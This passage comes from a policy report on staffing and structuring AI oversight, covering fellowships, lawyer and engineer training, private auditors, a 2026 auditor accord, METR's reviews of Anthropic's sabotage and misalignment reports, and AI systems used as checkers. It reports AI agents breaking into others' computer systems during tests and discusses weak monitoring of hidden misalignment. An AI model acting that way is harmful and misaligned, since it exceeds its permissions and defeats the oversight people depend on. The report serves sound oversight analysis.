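The report is more specific about the EU AI Office, which has struggled to fill its posts. Two former LawAI research scholars started there in 2025, and two more, along with a former summer fellow, were due to join in 2026. Five people is a substantial contribution to an office with about 140 staff, but only the former summer fellow can be credited directly to the fellowship. Other former fellows have gone to AI companies, universities and think tanks, but LawAI does not say how many went to each.

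### Whether the funders shape the fellows

Most of this training depends on gifts. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $6.5 million to Horizon from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022 and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also gave AAAS substantial support to place six AI specialists in Senate offices in 2023.

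Critics objected that year to both sources of funding. Companies were helping to pay for staff in offices that would write the laws on AI. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, also financed Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about catastrophic risks from future AI systems. Critics expected its fellows to draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as discrimination. One Horizon fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers. Some critics thought licensing would protect the largest companies from competition.

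Defenders of the fellowships reply that the host directs the work and elected members make the decisions. They add that congressional staff without a technical colleague hear from industry instead. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* argues that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap, and reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in a year and Google $16.5 million. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from companies such as Google and Nvidia. A year of advice from a fellow whom the office chose looks fairly independent by comparison.

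TechCongress shows that a programme can avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. It says in a recruitment notice that it takes no corporate money, that no funder provides more than 20 per cent of its budget, and that funders have no say in choosing or placing fellows.

Researchers have not measured whether fellows' advice follows their funders' views. They could compare bills and memos from offices that had a fellow with those from similar offices that did not, but the results would be hard to interpret because offices that ask for an AI fellow probably care about AI already. Company money is the more serious problem, because companies have a stake in particular bills. Foundation money probably has more influence on which subjects get fellows. A Horizon fellow can give honest advice and still be working on AI rather than housing because donors chose to fund AI.

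LawAI's director advised the EU AI Office on the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. LawAI now publishes a commentary on the rules and trains researchers to interpret them, and some of its former staff have joined the office, which enforces them. The office gains scarce expertise, but it may also get the same interpretation of the rules from its advisers, its staff and the published commentary. LawAI says it is independent of commercial and political influence, but its annual report thanks its donors without naming them. Naming the larger donors would let readers judge that claim.

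### Courses, a certificate and learning at work

Foundations also paid for some early academic work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of about $1.5 million to UCLA's law school, partly to hire two AI governance research fellows for three years (Open Philanthropy, *UCLA School of Law*). LawAI now pays $130,000 a year for a two-year fellowship that prepares people to apply for American law teaching posts (LawAI). The fellowship will train few people, but each one who becomes a professor can teach several hundred students.

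Law schools began adding AI courses quickly after 2023. When the American Bar Association surveyed them in the winter of 2023–24, just over half of the 29 that answered had courses about AI. Many of these courses teach how lawyers should use AI in their own work rather than how to regulate the companies that build it. Students who want more technical depth can take a joint degree, such as Stanford's in law and computer science, but that takes about four years and adds a second set of fees.

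Law school clinics have been slower to help with frontier models. Technology law clinics at Harvard and Berkeley take some AI cases. Environmental clinics could read public permits and use statutes that let residents sue, but frontier developers send their test results to the regulator in confidence, and few outsiders have a legal right that a student could enforce for them. Law schools report their graduates' jobs by type of employer, not by the courses they took, so we can't tell from those reports how many clinic students went into AI regulation.

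The IAPP, the privacy officers' association, has the quickest route. It began training for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate in 2023 and launched the exam in March 2024 (IAPP (2024)). Like the IAPP's main privacy certificate, the new one requires no degree or experience. The exam has 100 questions, 85 of them scored, and lasts two and three-quarter hours, according to IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. It covers how AI systems work, the laws that apply to them and how organisations should manage them.

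Candidates or their employers pay the $799 fee. Tech Jack Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification* reports about 4,000 holders but gives no source, and there seem to be no figures on their jobs. Many are probably privacy and compliance staff, since companies often add AI to their privacy teams' duties. IAPP says the certificate shows that its holder "can ensure safety and trust" in AI, which is far more than a multiple-choice exam can show.

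People who work at an AI company learn things that none of these programmes can teach. A lawyer on a developer's policy team can ask the engineers why a test failed and see unpublished results. Associates at law firms learn from clients' questions, but they see only the problems clients bring. Both jobs normally require a law degree or policy experience, and the employer pays. Neither AI companies nor law firms publish numbers, and much of what these people learn is confidential, so it reaches a regulator only if they go to work for one.

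### Two people check a safety framework

Suppose a regulator asks two new recruits to compare a company's published safety framework with the EU Code of Practice, which the company has signed. One is a lawyer with the IAPP certificate. The other is a machine learning engineer who has trained models for several years and has just started studying law. The framework is invented, but its clauses are realistic.

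| What the framework contains | Lawyer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| It covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Objects that the Code also names harmful manipulation | Accepts it |
| It has no forecast of when the company's models will reach the next risk tier | Objects that the Code requires one | Does not notice |
| The company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them | Objects that signatories may proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Accepts it, because a second dangerous model may add little harm to the first |
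| The company will run new tests when training compute has grown fourfold | Accepts it, because the Code lets companies base such triggers on compute | Objects that models can improve a great deal without it |
| A model is dangerous if it can solve half of 40 hacking tasks, with a safety margin of 5 percentage points | Accepts it, because the tier is measurable and has a margin | Objects that the margin is too small |

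The lawyer's first objection has a real parallel. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle the problem in other ways. The Code, published three months later, requires every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

The engineer's objection to the compute trigger takes one line of arithmetic. If the next model uses twice as much computing for training, and better methods get three times as much out of each unit, the company gains as much as it would from

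2 × 3 = 6 times the computing.

The trigger stays silent, because the company has only doubled the amount it used.

The five-point safety margin gives less protection than it appears to. The company will act if a model scores above 45 per cent, which means solving more than 18 of the 40 tasks. A model whose true success rate is exactly at the company's 50 per cent threshold would solve 18 or fewer, and so not trigger action, about 32 per cent of the time. Tossing a fair coin 40 times produces 18 heads or fewer equally often. With 400 tasks, the chance of missing such a model would be below 3 per cent.

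The lawyer saw that there was a margin and did not examine it further, and the engineer might have reported the 32 per cent as a technical weakness with no legal consequence. The Code requires a margin that is appropriate given the uncertainty, so together the two findings form an objection that the company has to answer.

Both recruits could also make mistakes that the table does not cover. If the company had not signed the Code, as Meta declined to do in 2025, the engineer might report every gap as a breach, even though the company could show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Neither recruit can tell from a published document whether the company follows it, so the regulator has to request internal records and have someone who can read them.

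### Teaching lawyers about AI or engineers about law

One side of this dispute would start with practising lawyers. They far outnumber the machine learning engineers willing to work on regulation, and companies already rely on them to turn new laws into procedures. Experienced lawyers also know how a company can satisfy the wording of a rule while avoiding its purpose. The Justice Department's computer crime prosecutors show that lawyers can learn enough about a technology to question specialists well. ML4Good, which runs courses on AI safety, has been preparing a seminar on frontier AI for practising lawyers and data protection officers.

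The argument against short courses is that AI changes quickly, and a lawyer who finishes one may know the terms but be unable to tell when an answer is wrong. The prosecutors had technical colleagues to learn from, but a certificate holder in a compliance department may never meet anyone who tests models.

Patent agents support the case for teaching law to engineers, since they learn one body of law and practise it without a law degree. The rules for frontier models are also short enough for an engineer to learn. An engineer with a checklist of the Code's requirements would have found the missing risk and the missing forecast in an afternoon. But a checklist would not have helped the engineer spot the problem with the clause about rivals, which the engineer considered and thought reasonable. Engineers also cost more to hire, and studying law would take them away from the research that makes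 them worth hiring.

A regulator would do better to start by training engineers. The safety margin was the hardest fault to find in the framework, and the lawyer would have needed some statistics and experience of testing to spot it. The engineer would only need to learn the Code well and have a lawyer check the result. The balance is different inside companies, because lawyers and privacy officers already do the work and will continue to, whether or not anyone trains them.

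Either way, the recruits would learn fastest by working on the same document. Horizon already gives lawyers and engineers the same training, but it teaches them to write memos. An exercise like the one above would add perhaps a day to that training.

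## Proposals for who should check AI models, 2023 to 2026

People who can understand a safety framework need an employer with access to the models and no reason to be lenient. Since 2023, the main candidates for checking AI models have been a larger public agency, a reserve of outside experts, private firms licensed by the government and, for much of the work, other AI systems. In autumn 2026, the United States began with a looser arrangement, in which AI companies choose and hire their own auditors.

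### A larger agency, or a reserve

The draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill, would put $100 million into CAISSI, which has about $15 million for 2026. How much that would buy depends on how long it has to last. A tester at British salaries costs roughly $251,000 a year. If CAISSI spent a quarter of the money on computing, it could employ

$75 million ÷ $251,000 ≈ 300 people

for one year, or about 60 people for five. The first figure is larger than the whole of AISI, and the second is probably smaller than CAISSI's present staff.

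Public employees can get security clearance, and they have nothing to sell to the company. But an agency answers to whichever administration is in power. The administration removed one CAISSI director after four days and told the centre to pause its public reports. A budget six times as large would not have prevented either action. Congress could protect CAISSI better by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish its findings after a set delay.

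A national laboratory would be further from politics. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so most of their scientists are not on the federal pay scale, and several laboratories already have supercomputers and staff with security clearances. But the laboratories are also customers of the AI companies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Weapons laboratories also classify much of what they learn, so outsiders might see even less of their findings than of CAISI's.

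The Institute for Law & AI proposed in 2025 that the government keep a reserve of outside experts to call up in a crisis. The reserve could include people who would work for the government for five weeks but not for five years. It would be valuable mainly because security clearances and conflict-of-interest checks could be done in advance, since they can take months, which is too long to wait once a model is out on the internet.

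The problem with a reserve is that its members' regular jobs can create conflicts of interest. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, among them Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. Their advice on buying software may be useful. But if OpenAI's own model caused the emergency, its product officer could not investigate it, and OpenAI would be unlikely to want Meta's technology chief reading its training records. The EU's AI Act avoids this by requiring members of its scientific panel, which can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, to be independent of AI developers. That excludes most people with recent experience of building the largest models. A reserve would also help little with the routine reading of reports, where most problems would first appear.

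### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known private scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to check AI models, and the government would supervise them instead of the developers. Private regulators could pay market salaries and could rewrite a test in a week.

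Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary certification scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer certified by an authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write software that shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find, but not the developer. This protection gives companies a strong reason to join, but it also removes one of the pressures that makes them careful, so the public would depend heavily on the quality of the certification. The draft Great American AI Act also provides for licensed private verifiers.

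Both schemes share a weakness with the licensed site professionals of Massachusetts, because a developer that chooses its checker can choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to catch this by measuring outcomes and withdrawing licences. That works for frequent events, such as minor data leaks, but not for rare disasters. Suppose the government will accept one serious accident per 100 company-years. A strict private regulator achieves that, while a lax one allows five. Each looks after three companies for two years, which makes six company-years. The chance of a spotless record is

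strict: 0.99⁶ ≈ 94 per cent

lax: 0.95⁶ ≈ 74 per cent.

The lax regulator would look perfect about three times in four. The government would also have to examine the regulator's methods, and it needs its own testers to do that.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how to pay private checkers. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when some factories received a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated a sample of their measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories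 then polluted less. For AI models, the central fund would be easier to copy than the repeat measurements, because a model's willingness to deceive is much harder to measure than dust in a chimney.

### Six companies agree to hire auditors

The American companies will choose and pay their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, though its text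 leaves room for turning these steps into law later.

On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the administration's Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce the controls, which are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as agents from two of the companies did that summer. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to meet by the same date.

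The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards they are meant to check are due, and the first board meetings may have little to review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If the auditors are good, starting early could help, because they can object to draft controls before anyone builds them.

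Older kinds of private checker help to show what is missing.

| Checker | Who decides that they are qualified | Who chooses and pays them | Who checks their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants who audit American listed companies | State boards, after an exam | The client | A national oversight board |
| Licensed site professionals in Massachusetts | A state board, after an exam and years of experience | The owner of the site | The same board, and state auditors |
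| Model validators in banks | The bank | The bank | Bank examiners |
| AI auditors under the accord | The AI company | The AI company | The company's own board committee |

Accountants had no outside inspectors either until 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, the accountants had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. But accountants are licensed and work in a century-old field with detailed rules, so first-year AI audits will probably have more gaps, and no outside inspector will count them.

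Inspectors also need oversight. From 2015 the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, partly by hiring people from the board, and it improved the paperwork before the inspectors came. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An AI evaluator who joins a developer could similarly bring along the test questions.

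The accord may have more legal force than Trump's phrase "morally binding" suggests. In its case against Eli Lilly, the FTC treated a broken privacy promise as deception, though no statute had required the promise. If a company publicly claims to follow the accord but does not, the FTC, whose chairman sits on the Super Intelligence Force, might bring a similar case. But the promise is so vague that a company could probably satisfy it by hiring almost anybody.

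### What METR could and could not establish

METR's work on Anthropic is the closest thing so far to the audits promised in the accord. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but found several of the supporting claims weak.

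Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used its model and cited the results as evidence that the model could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and found that the company's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to show much about risk. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research, and because no one had publicly reported a case where it had.

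For the October 2026 review, METR had only documents to work from. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, on a chain of claims. The first is that Anthropic's models probably do not have strong abilities to act covertly. Later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that, if it existed, safeguards would probably catch much of the harm.

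Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They were also not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

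This result is useful, even though METR itself called the review relatively lightweight. Outsiders learned which part of the argument mattered most, and that part will not last, because each new model is more capable. Someone who read only the company's conclusion might have expected the same reasoning to cover the next model. But METR could not find out whether the internal report had left anything out, or observe what the monitoring system missed.

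Anthropic had by then promised much closer access. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that every frontier company host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, described the first step. From 15 October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as its own risk team does, with company computers and desks, and Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analyses.

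The company could still redact confidential facts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers stated their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much is missing, though they still have to rely on METR's account of what the missing evidence shows.

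Gyges (2026) argues in a hostile newsletter article, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, and $10 million of its recent funding came through a programme paid for by a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. An accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

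Gyges goes too far in treating the ties as proof that METR cannot criticise Anthropic, since METR has done so in writing several times this year. Gyges's points about size and power are harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan alone, with legal authority, and they still did not follow up when the bank changed its model. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is accurate about the desks and passwords, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can dismiss METR's six people at any time.

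### AI systems as checkers

Some of the work of checking AI models is already too large for people to do by hand. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of a model breaking into someone else's system. The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of records. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, and the missing set contained a fourth case.

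Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. At five minutes per record, people would have needed about 767,000 hours to read them, or a year's work for more than 400 people. Claude found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

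No agency or auditor could have hired enough people to do this, which is the best argument for automated checking. But the search also shows how hard it is to know how well the checker works. Finding all four known cases sounds like a perfect score. A checker that caught only 70 per cent of such cases would also find all four

0.7⁴ ≈ 24 per cent of the time.

An examiner would want a better test, such as hiding 100 invented break-ins among the records. If a checker found 70 per cent of them, everyone could see that it had missed about 30. The examiner, rather than the company, should write the invented cases and use a different developer's model for part of the search, because a company's model might fail to flag habits in other models that its own training also gave it, or might treat them as normal.

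Anthropic's August report also included Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. An AI reviewer may well find a contradiction that people missed. Claude could not provide an independent review, however, because Anthropic trained it and it belonged to the same family of models as the ones under assessment. AI systems can do most of the reading for an official, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a break-in and sign the result.

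### Where the older sectors stop being a guide

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew lessons for AI from other high-tech sectors in *New rules?* (2024), and a 2026 working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, drew them from financial services. An earlier Ada Lovelace paper, *Safe before sale* (2023), took the US Food and Drug Administration as its model. It recommended that developers bear the burden of proving safety, that officials examine the most important evidence themselves with help from outside evaluators, and that compulsory fees from industry pay for it. Such fees would also address the main objection to the accord's auditors, provided a public body collected the money and chose who received it.

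Bank supervisors, the closest parallel, could hire economists from universities, which taught and published much of the mathematics behind value at risk. The Radio Commission borrowed engineers from the Navy and the Bureau of Standards, since the government was a large user of radio. Neither source works as well for frontier AI, because most universities cannot afford to train the largest models, and the armed forces buy theirs from the few companies that build them, which keep many of their methods secret. An agency therefore has to recruit from the firms it will oversee, or have its staff learn by working inside them, as six of METR's staff are doing.

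The pay gap is also wider in AI. A new patent attorney can earn about twice as much as a junior patent examiner, while a researcher at a leading lab can earn more than five times AISI's top technical salary. No special pay authority has ever closed a gap that wide, and Congress would probably reject a pay scale that tried to. Licensed private firms could come closer to matching lab salaries, but they would pass the cost on to the developers they check, which again raises the problem of who pays.

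Speed separates AI from other regulated industries less than people often claim. Bank supervisors took more than three years to settle the rules for trading models, and their 2011 guidance on model risk lasted fifteen years, while AI companies release important models every few months. But a regulator does not have to rewrite a duty to test honestly for each new model, just as it does not rewrite the duty to keep honest accounts for each new product. The tests themselves do have to change. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. An agency that always took that long would spend much of its time describing models that companies had already replaced. It could instead read the claims about each model quickly and save deep reviews for the company's methods, which change less often.

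A more basic difficulty, in Cotra's view, is that AI companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could show to be true or false, so talk of audits is running ahead of the science. An accountant can compare a balance sheet with a bank statement, and an engineer in the 1930s could check a station's signal with a meter. An auditor has no comparable way to check a company's claim that its model is unlikely to have hidden aims. Accountants would have caught the fraud at McKesson & Robbins if they had only checked whether the stock was in the warehouse. In the first years, AI auditors could likewise do more good by checking narrower claims, such as whether the company ran the tests it described, kept every record and gave its testers as much time as it said.

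Checking even narrow claims requires access to things that companies guard closely. Bank examiners work under similar confidentiality, but the law lets them read almost everything, and the bank does not decide which parts of their findings to black out. AI companies have some reason for secrecy, since publishing a training method could help a rival with weaker safeguards, and publishing test questions would spoil them. A regulator could keep both secret and still publish its conclusions, together with a list of the evidence it had seen and withheld, as METR did. The regulator, rather than the companies, would have to decide what stays secret, and no American agency yet has that power.
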